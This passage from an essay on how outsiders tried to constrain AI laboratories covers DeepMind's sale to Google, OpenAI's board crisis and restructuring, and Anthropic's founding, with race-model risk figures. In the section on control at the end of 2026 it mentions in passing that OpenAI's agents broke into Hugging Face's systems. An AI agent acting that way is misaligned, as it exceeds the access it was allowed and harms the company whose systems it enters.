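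This worry is mostly out of date in 2026, because developers publish benchmark results when they release a model and public indexes rank it within days. Keeping a list of names secret would do very little to stop teams from learning about each other's progress, and regulators need to know whom a law would cover. The case for secrecy is stronger for assessments, prepared for governments, of how far along each laboratory is with its unreleased models. But Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust between teams.

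Teams can also use a list to count their rivals, and a long list could do harm if a team believed every project on it was a serious rival. In the version of the model where nobody knows anyone's capability, with µ at 2 and maximum enmity, a team chooses a safety level of 0.4 if it believes it is one of five teams and 0.03 if it believes it is one of 72. Most of the 72 projects were never serious competitors, so a shorter list of the large ones would have been more accurate and less alarming.

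A list's information about rivals' intentions may matter more than its information about their progress. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity through shared discoveries, joint projects and common aims. With five teams and µ at 2, the risk is 45% when enmity is halved and all teams know everything about each other, compared with 60% when teams are fully hostile and know nothing. Fitzgerald and colleagues had reported that many projects shared staff and said they wanted to benefit humanity. If the laboratories had believed this of each other, publishing it might have made the race safer.

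## DeepMind: conditions attached to a sale

People concerned about AI safety took an interest in DeepMind years before anyone surveyed the field. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. In 2011, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, invested early and became an adviser. Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, also invested. At the time, Thiel was a major donor to the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on making advanced AI safe. Elon Musk was another early investor.

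Musk and Tallinn invested to gain access. Musk said in a television interview in June 2014 that he had bought into AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, not to make a return. Tallinn has given a similar reason for his investments, which let him talk about safety with the people building AI. But a small shareholder can't normally stop a sale. According to his biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind himself when he heard that Google wanted it. He failed, and in January 2014 Google bought the company for a reported $400 million to $650 million. The investors then no longer had shares to give them access. Google already owned DeepMind by 2015, when the commenter on Constantin's article wrote about winning the company over while it was small.

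### What Google agreed to

The founders had the most bargaining power just before they signed, when they could still sell to someone else or not sell at all. Facebook had reportedly been in talks with them too. Tallinn later told The Guardian, in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, that to the best of his knowledge Google's offer was not the highest, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee ethics and safety, though he had not seen the details of the negotiations. If he is right, the founders and investors accepted a lower price partly to get the board.

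Hustad's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* described the board as part of the deal, but Google had not announced it. A leak to a technology news site made it public, and senior people at DeepMind later confirmed it. The founders also said in interviews that Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders know these conditions only from what people at DeepMind have said.

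The evidence for the most ambitious terms is weaker. 9to5Google repeats them from an article in The Economist's magazine 1843, which relied on an unnamed person familiar with the transaction. This person said that Google and DeepMind signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the purchase, which stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create.

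| Condition | Who has described it | What outsiders know about it since |
|---|---|---|
| An ethics and safety board | Hassabis and others at DeepMind, on the record | Hassabis said in 2016 that it had convened; nobody has published its decisions |
| No military or intelligence use | The founders, in interviews | Google agreed in 2026 to supply AI models for classified military networks |
| No unilateral control of DeepMind's intellectual property by Google | One unnamed person, relayed by 9to5Google | Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023 |
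| Board control of any AGI | The same unnamed person | No public sign that anyone has invoked it |

### Whether the board had power

In the three years after the sale, The Guardian asked about the board several times and received one answer on the record. In January 2016, Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board, that its discussions were confidential, and that its purpose for the moment was to educate its members. He said nothing major had happened that would warrant an announcement. DeepMind would not say who the members were. The board may have gone on to make decisions, but no public record shows that it ever blocked or changed anything.

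The ethics board met at least once, at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, quotes the book's account of the meeting. According to the book, Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard to double-cross Hassabis. They went on to back OpenAI, which its founders meant as a counterweight to Google. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best AI developers into one team, sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project. A single team under an ethics board would have needed no treaty with rivals, but the meeting helped to create a rival, because outsiders with enough standing to oversee a laboratory may also have enough money to start one.

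In October 2017 DeepMind opened a research unit on ethics and society. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) noted that this was not the promised board, whose membership was still unknown.

Nick Bostrom defended the board's slow start. He told The Guardian that the board was meant for long-term issues, so setting it up well was probably more important than setting it up quickly. He also said he could not think of another case in which a small group had sold itself to a large company and set up a mechanism to make the buyer use its inventions safely.

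The board would not necessarily have lasted longer if it had been public. DeepMind had a second, public panel for its work with British hospitals, with unpaid members who could speak freely. It closed after Google decided in 2018 to absorb the health team. In 2019 Google also announced an outside council on AI ethics, with eight members and four meetings planned for that year. Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* that Google dropped the council after barely more than a week because of controversy over several of its members. Critics could at least see these two bodies and object to how Google ran them, which nobody outside could do for the board that was supposed to oversee AGI.

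### The attempt to win independence

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence within Alphabet, the parent company Google created in 2015. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). They argued that a single company should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching, according to an excerpt from the same report in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

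The Journal relied on unnamed sources for these plans and for the call. It is unclear whether the board Hassabis described was the 2014 board with new members or a replacement. Either way, Tallinn had understood that Google was promising a neutral board, and seven years later Google's managers held most of the seats.

By then the founders had little to bargain with. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed it. Google owned the code and the computers and employed the staff. A contract signed in 2014 could not have covered every decision over the next decade, and the owner normally makes the decisions a contract doesn't cover. Economists call this the residual right of control. The founders were asking Google to give back part of this right, which was most of what it had bought.

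Even the promises in the contract needed someone to enforce them. The founders would have had to take legal action against their employer. The former investors had sold their shares, and the members of the board had agreed to keep its business confidential. The public had no standing and could not read the terms. The founders could still threaten to resign, which may be why Google kept talking to them for so long, but if they had resigned, they would have lost whatever influence they had left.

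A seller who wants conditions to last has to keep some means of enforcing them, such as shares that carry a veto or a right to recover the technology if the buyer breaks them. Buyers pay less for a company with these restrictions. The reported clause on intellectual property sounds like an attempt at this, but nobody can tell how strong it was without seeing the text.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Hassabis ran the combined group, Google DeepMind, which gave him more staff and computing power. The merger also made a promise about "DeepMind's technology" much harder to apply, because both groups built the Gemini models that followed.

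### Weapons

Google had made a wider promise in public. In 2018 its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025, as Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google's Pentagon Partnership* (2026) recounts. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. He may have changed his mind as the technology and world politics changed, or he may have given way to his employer. Either way, he was the person best placed to defend the 2014 condition, and he no longer supported a general ban.

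In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The contract allows "any lawful government purpose". IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* says that it restricts domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, relaying a report by The Information, says that Google has no right to control or veto how the government uses the models. Google had little more power to enforce its conditions than DeepMind's founders had to enforce theirs after selling the company to Google.

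Whether the deal broke the 2014 agreement depends on wording that nobody outside the companies has seen. The condition may have covered only what DeepMind made before the merger, or the parties may have changed it since.

Google DeepMind's main safety promises are now in its Frontier Safety Framework, which it published in May 2024 and has since revised. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra precautions could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. The company tests its models for signs that they are approaching these levels. If a model is approaching one, the framework calls for tighter security around the model's weights and a review of its safeguards before release.

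Such commitments are public, so outsiders can at least compare them with what the company does. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing it of breaking commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul. They could embarrass Google but not force it to keep them. Google also wrote the framework itself and can rewrite it, as it did its principles on weapons.

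### The case for having sold

The sale may have done more for safety by keeping Hassabis in charge than through any of its conditions. According to 9to5Google, DeepMind could have stayed independent in 2014, but Google offered it computing power and cash. Without them, DeepMind might have fallen behind or sold later to a buyer that promised nothing. Instead, Hassabis, who took the risks seriously, ran one of the strongest laboratories for more than 12 years after the sale. He signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he supported a slowdown in 2026.

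There is some evidence that Hassabis's caution affected what DeepMind did. In September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow rules against harmful answers, but did not release it. Hassabis said the following January that it was right to be cautious. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Google spent 2023 trying to catch up, with Hassabis leading the effort from April. His caution may have delayed one product by a few months, though DeepMind also had less need than OpenAI to sell anything. It is hard to identify a decision after ChatGPT's release that a less worried chief executive would have made differently.

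Hassabis's position also depended more on his value to Google than on any contract, and it did not last. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He wrote to staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to influence what came next, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis may still influence Pichai, but he gave up daily control when, by his own estimate, it was about to matter most.

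### What the staff can bargain with

Google's employees are now asking for much of what DeepMind's founders thought they had won. Nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter in May 2024 against the company's military contracts, and about 600 Google employees signed a petition against the Pentagon deal in April 2026. Neither worked. Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* contrasts this with 2018, when a letter and resignations ended Google's part in Maven. This time Google said it was "proud" to support national security. Seven other companies were also on the Pentagon's list, so a refusal by Google would have affected the military less than in 2018.

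On 5 May the London staff asked Google to recognise two unions. Their demands included a return to the 2018 pledge, an independent ethics body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. Engadget reported that workers had voted in April to unionise, while Google said there had been no vote. Both can be true, since a vote among union members is not the formal ballot that British law provides for.

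Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June. According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, he wrote that senior management had insisted Google would not sign such a deal. Two more researchers resigned in October. One of them, Sofia Liguori, objected to Google's current work with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasted her with people who had quit AI companies because they feared AI would turn on humanity. The other, Andreas Kirsch, said Google's oversight is too weak both for classified military use and for the safe development of superintelligence, according to Știrile ProTV's *Val de demisii la Google din cauza contractelor militare pentru inteligența artificială*, a Romanian account of a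 BBC report.

Employees have one advantage over the founders, because Google has to keep paying for their work, while the founders could sell the company only once. Axios reported in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and some of its sources inside Google partly blamed low morale. Some staff have considered "research strikes", in which they would refuse to work on particular projects.

The unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that rules on union recognition, to trigger a ballot. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing WIRED, put the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, while *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), written on 1 December, gave it as 1,200. The vote had not taken place by then. Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. If the unions win, Google must recognise them,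 but British law would require it to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. It would not have to discuss military contracts or an ethics board.

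## OpenAI: a charter, a donor's board seat and a dismissed chief executive

OpenAI's founders tried to do without an owner, unlike DeepMind's, who had relied on promises from theirs. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk shared his worry about Google, and feared in particular that Demis Hassabis would end up in control of AGI. That December they and a group of researchers announced OpenAI as a non-profit, with pledges of $1 billion.

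Over the next decade, people tried to hold OpenAI to its mission through its legal form, a donor's seat on its board, the board's power to dismiss the chief executive, and charity law.

### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware as a non-profit, so it had no shareholders. Its directors owed their duty to its mission, and nobody could take control by buying shares. But donations would not cover the computing power the founders thought they needed, so in 2017 they discussed adding a for-profit company. Musk wanted to control it, the others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

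Two months later OpenAI published a charter. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and declared that OpenAI's primary duty was to humanity. It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

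The race model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how much such a promise could reduce the risk of disaster. With two fully hostile teams that know each other's capability, and µ at 2, the risk is 42%. If one team always steps aside when it is behind, and the other team believes it will, the other team has no reason to take risks in the half of all races that it leads. The overall risk then falls to 21%. If both teams make the promise, the risk falls to zero.

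In practice OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival was value-aligned, how careful it was and how close it was to success, and a competitor is a poor judge of all three. When two laboratories are nearly level, each can expect to finish first, and then neither has to step aside. There is no public sign that OpenAI ever applied the clause.

OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and put it under the non-profit's control. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026). In return, Microsoft was to receive a share of future profits, capped at 100 times its initial investment, but no board seat. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) cited the charter clause and the cap on returns as evidence that the company's structure gave it good incentives.

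OpenAI has since given up the cap, and the clause is in doubt. In April 2026 Altman published five new principles that omit the clause, and Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, Altman wrote that OpenAI might sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further. He also reserved the right to change course.

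OpenAI still had the original charter on its website in late June 2026. In October 2025 it had promised California that its new company would publish the charter, which is a weaker commitment than promising to follow it. Delaware's attorney general described the commitment more strongly, as one to use the charter's principles in carrying out the mission. A court might one day have to decide whether that includes helping a competitor.

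### Thirty million dollars and a seat

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, wanted to influence OpenAI from outside. When OpenAI asked it for money for safety research, it proposed a larger arrangement. Open Philanthropy would give $10 million a year for three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director.

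Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) gives unusually frank reasons for the grant. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and much less from OpenAI's use of the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few companies that were trying to build transformative AI and had the talent to do so, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also found planning ten years ahead very hard, so it preferred being in a position to respond to a range of situations over betting on one line of research.

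This is the argument for building ties with a known laboratory in case strong AI comes early, and Open Philanthropy chose its target very well. The two companies it named in 2017 were both among the leaders nine years later.

Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy had at first disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it might be important to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 it knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI, though it expected some in future.

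The two organisations also had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. They gave it better information about OpenAI than most donors could have got, but made it harder to judge OpenAI impartially.

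Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was too small to matter to a company with OpenAI's backing, so OpenAI must have been getting something else. He thought this was a leading safety funder's endorsement of OpenAI as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

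Hoffman was probably right about the endorsement, but he underestimated how much the money mattered, because most of the $1 billion in pledges never arrived. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. By those figures, Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of all donations, during the years when OpenAI built its first large language models. This strengthens another criticism, that the grant helped a company that later sped up the race. Karnofsky has since agreed that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare.

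The seat's effect is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy had planned a thorough review after three years of whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, but no such review is public. A commenter with some knowledge of the arrangement, replying to the forum post *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, and that it is generally difficult to show what a single director changed. The commenter also rejected the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant, saying Altman's attitude had been that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join and that it was no problem if it didn't. This account somewhat weakens the charge that Open Philanthropy sped up the race, but it also suggests that Open Philanthropy had little bargaining power.

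Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In 2023 she and three other directors voted to dismiss Altman.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit had six directors in November 2023. Three worked there: Altman, the president and chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and the board had not agreed on replacements. A simple majority could dismiss the chief executive or remove a director. Investors in the subsidiary had no vote, and OpenAI had warned them in writing that its duty to its mission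 came before their profits.

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever asked Altman by message to join a video call at noon the next day. The directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive.

On Friday the four directors dismissed Altman on the call. They took Brockman off the board but asked him to stay at the company. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no examples. Microsoft heard only minutes before the public did. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that evening.

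By Saturday investors were pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was now in doubt. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with wrongdoing or with the company's safety or financial practices. He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.

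On Sunday Altman went back to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. According to press reports, the directors also approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and running both companies, and he declined. Murati had sided with Altman, and late that night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

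On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and all its members resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

The remaining three directors negotiated through Tuesday, and late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman did not immediately get his board seat back, and he accepted an investigation into what had happened.

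The directors gave fuller reasons only later. Toner said in a May 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever later testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other.

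The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and reported in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, that it had dismissed Altman over a loss of trust rather than a concern about product safety, and that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Altman then rejoined the board.

### Why the votes were not enough

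The four directors' decision to dismiss the chief executive was valid, and no court overruled it. They reversed it because they could not run the laboratory without its staff.

The board controlled a legal entity that owned the models, the name and the contracts. Microsoft supplied the computers and had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. Once it had offered to hire everyone at OpenAI, it could have rebuilt most of the laboratory itself. Nadella told an interviewer that week that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would still have the people, the computing power and the intellectual property.

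Microsoft's offer of jobs for all the staff also made it easier for them to resign together. Mass resignations are usually hard to organise, because an employee who resigns alone loses a job and barely hurts the company. Most of the staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since they were about to sell shares that would have been worth far less in a company without its leaders.

By Monday the directors had poor options. If they held out, the same people would probably build the same technology inside Microsoft, which had no charter, no profit cap and no board with a duty to humanity. The employees complained in their letter that directors had told managers destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That may have been true if OpenAI's work ended with the company, but much less so if Microsoft was going to continue the work.

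Open Philanthropy had obtained a board seat for $30 million. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion without getting one, but it had much more influence over the outcome. In Maas's terms, the board had a lever, but other people could undo what the board did with it.

Part of the failure was tactical. The directors gave the staff no evidence, hadn't prepared Microsoft and chose an interim chief executive who wanted Altman back. If they had published Toner's examples on Friday afternoon, they might have kept enough of the staff on their side to survive. They had kept their plans secret because they feared, probably rightly, that Altman would organise against them if he found out. However much the structure was to blame, the dispute was a poor test of a safety veto, because the directors asked the staff to accept an unexplained dismissal rather than a delay or a lost product for the sake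 of safety.

### The attorneys general

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that, according to Mint, would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without caps on profit. Its first plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters and assets, could object because they supervise charities in their states. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

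Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review in October 2024 and hired her own financial adviser. In April 2025 a coalition that included former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking her and Rob Bonta of California to stop the conversion. In May OpenAI changed its plan to keep the non-profit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. Campaigners, Musk's lawsuit and bad publicity may also have contributed, but only the officials could have blocked the conversion on the public's behalf.

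Like DeepMind's founders in 2014, they negotiated when the other side needed their agreement. Their one large advantage was that they could still go to court after the deal closed. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a new public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which California Attorney General Bonta's office signed with OpenAI on 27 October, sets out most of the terms.

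| Power | Who holds it | Where it is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the company's directors | The Foundation's board, through a special class of shares | The same board can decide to give up the shares |
| Approve a change to the company's mission, a change of control or a sale of its main assets | The Foundation's board | It must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of mission or control |
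| Stop the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI can change the committee's powers if it tells the attorney general first |
| Decide questions of safety and security | The company's directors, who may consider only the mission | Shareholders' interests still count in other decisions |
| Take OpenAI to court over the agreement | California's attorney general | The state has a right to notice and information but no general veto |

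The rule on safety decisions is stricter than the ordinary law for such companies, but its effect depends on what counts as a safety decision. Releasing a model a month early to match a competitor is both a commercial and a safety decision, and the directors will usually be the ones classifying it.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he helped to fund. By then he owned a competitor, xAI. According to OpenAI's court filing *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), California's attorney general refused his request for relator status, which would have let him sue on the public's behalf. Musk continued with his own claims in federal court.

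Musk wanted a judge to remove Altman, unwind the 2025 restructuring and award damages. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* puts the damages at $150 billion, while SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) gives a range of $79 billion to $134 billion. OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that Musk himself had accepted by 2018 that OpenAI would need a for-profit arm and large investors.

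On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury rejected Musk's claims after less than two hours of deliberation. It found that he had sued too late, because the time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict immediately. A claim under competition law remained open, and Musk said he would appeal.

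The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. A donor who suspects that a charity is drifting from its purpose has to sue early, when the evidence is thin, or risk losing the right to sue. Musk testified that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from knowing they have done it. For most outsiders, the practical way to enforce a charity's mission is to persuade an attorney general to act. Attorneys general have limited staff, and they must also face voters in a state that benefits from the company's taxes and jobs. California's memorandum with OpenAI begins with several paragraphs about the company's contribution to the state's economy.

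### Control at the end of 2026

The Foundation has the formal power to replace the company's entire board, but it would mostly be removing its own directors. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a one-year review by critics of the restructuring, counts 11 directors at the Foundation, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, Open Philanthropy's adviser in 2017, who joined in September 2026. California had required the Foundation to have a second director who was not on the company's board by late October.

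Christiano is one of the best-known researchers on AI alignment, and few candidates could have better suited people who wanted safety-minded directors at OpenAI. But he has only one of 11 votes. OpenAI appointed him some weeks after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, when it badly needed credibility on safety, and *OpenAI Report Card* treats the appointment as public relations. He could be both a strong choice and a public relations one. In that case, the kind of endorsement Hoffman described in 2017 would again have been part of what OpenAI got in return for a board seat.

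The critics also list business ties between OpenAI and its leaders. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares, and Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Some of the critics' other charges are overstated. The memorandum does not require the Foundation to staff the safety committee properly, though the critics claim it does. It does require the company to lend the Foundation staff and research without charge when the Foundation reasonably asks. The critics also say that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on a tax form, as Mint reports, but under the memorandum the version in its certificate of incorporation is binding, and that version did not change.

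The Foundation's wealth is a less obvious problem. At the end of 2025 it held about $140 billion of OpenAI's equity and rights to a further $27 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and it gave away about $41 million that year. If its safety committee stopped a release and the company's value fell by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on its equity alone, or 34 times its grants for the year. The directors' duty is to the mission, not the size of the endowment, but the Foundation also hopes to do good with that endowment, so a director could sincerely oppose a costly halt.

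The committee's power to halt a release is still easier to use than the power the board used in 2023. Staff are less likely to resign together over a postponed model than over a dismissed leader, and the committee can act without persuading the company's shareholders. But the 2025 terms do not stop employees who disagree from leaving for a competitor, and several more laboratories could hire them now than in 2023.

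OpenAI is also preparing to take on many more shareholders. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead. Except for one class of stock, OpenAI needs the Foundation's consent to issue shares that vote on directors, so new investors need not gain formal control, which Microsoft also lacked in 2023.

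## Anthropic: founding a laboratory in order to influence the others

The founders of Anthropic had already tried to influence a laboratory from the inside. Dario Amodei ran research at OpenAI until late 2020. He and six colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 because they were concerned that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). Their early backers shared this concern. Jaan Tallinn, who had lost access to DeepMind when Google bought out its investors, led a $124 million funding round in May 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who gave money to AI safety, led a $580 million round the next year.

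The founders believed that strong AI was coming whether or not they helped to build it. If so, they argued, the world would be better off with a safety-minded company among the leaders. Such a company could study dangers that appear only in the most capable models, adopt precautions that rivals would feel pressure to copy, and warn governments with the authority of a company that builds the technology. In a March 2023 statement of its views, Anthropic put most weight on the safety research.

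Founding a laboratory gets around Constantin's difficulty, since people who can't tell who will build strong AI can try to build it themselves. Founders also don't have to persuade anyone else to take precautions, at least while they run the company, but they do add one more competitor to the field.

### What another competitor costs

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much risk another laboratory adds. With two fully hostile laboratories that know each other's capability, and µ at 2, the chance of disaster is 42%. A third laboratory that behaves like the other two raises it to 53%. If the third instead takes every precaution, whatever the others do, solving the model again gives 42%, the same as if it had never entered. It wins only about one race in 24, always safely, but in other races its rivals cut their own precautions to get past it, which cancels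 out the benefit of its safe wins.

In the model, a completely careful newcomer leaves the risk unchanged, while one that races like everybody else adds 11 points. Any benefit has to come from things the model leaves out, mainly research and influence.

Anthropic was fairly careful at first. It had trained a version of Claude, its main model, by the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research and released Claude only in March 2023, after ChatGPT. Some people in the field believed the company had promised not to advance the state of the art, and were dismayed in March 2024 when Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on many published benchmarks. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls asking Anthropic employees about an apparent breach of that promise, and says many of them disputed that there had been one.

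Anthropic responds to the charge that it sped up the race by saying the race would have happened without it. That is plausible for the early years, when OpenAI and Google had more money and OpenAI set off the commercial boom, but it is harder to believe now. NPR describes Anthropic and OpenAI as neck and neck since 2023. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up 1,300%, and growth that fast gives its competitors a reason to hurry.

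The founders' departure may also have weakened OpenAI, because they took some of its most safety-minded staff with them. But Anthropic gave the researchers who stayed behind another good place to work, which increased their bargaining power. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's alignment research, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks.

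The claim about research has held up in part. In May 2024 Anthropic's researchers identified millions of "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company was then selling. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, and finding them required access to the model's weights. But OpenAI published similar work on GPT-4 the following month, so it is less clear that the field needed another laboratory for this research.

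### A policy for rivals to copy

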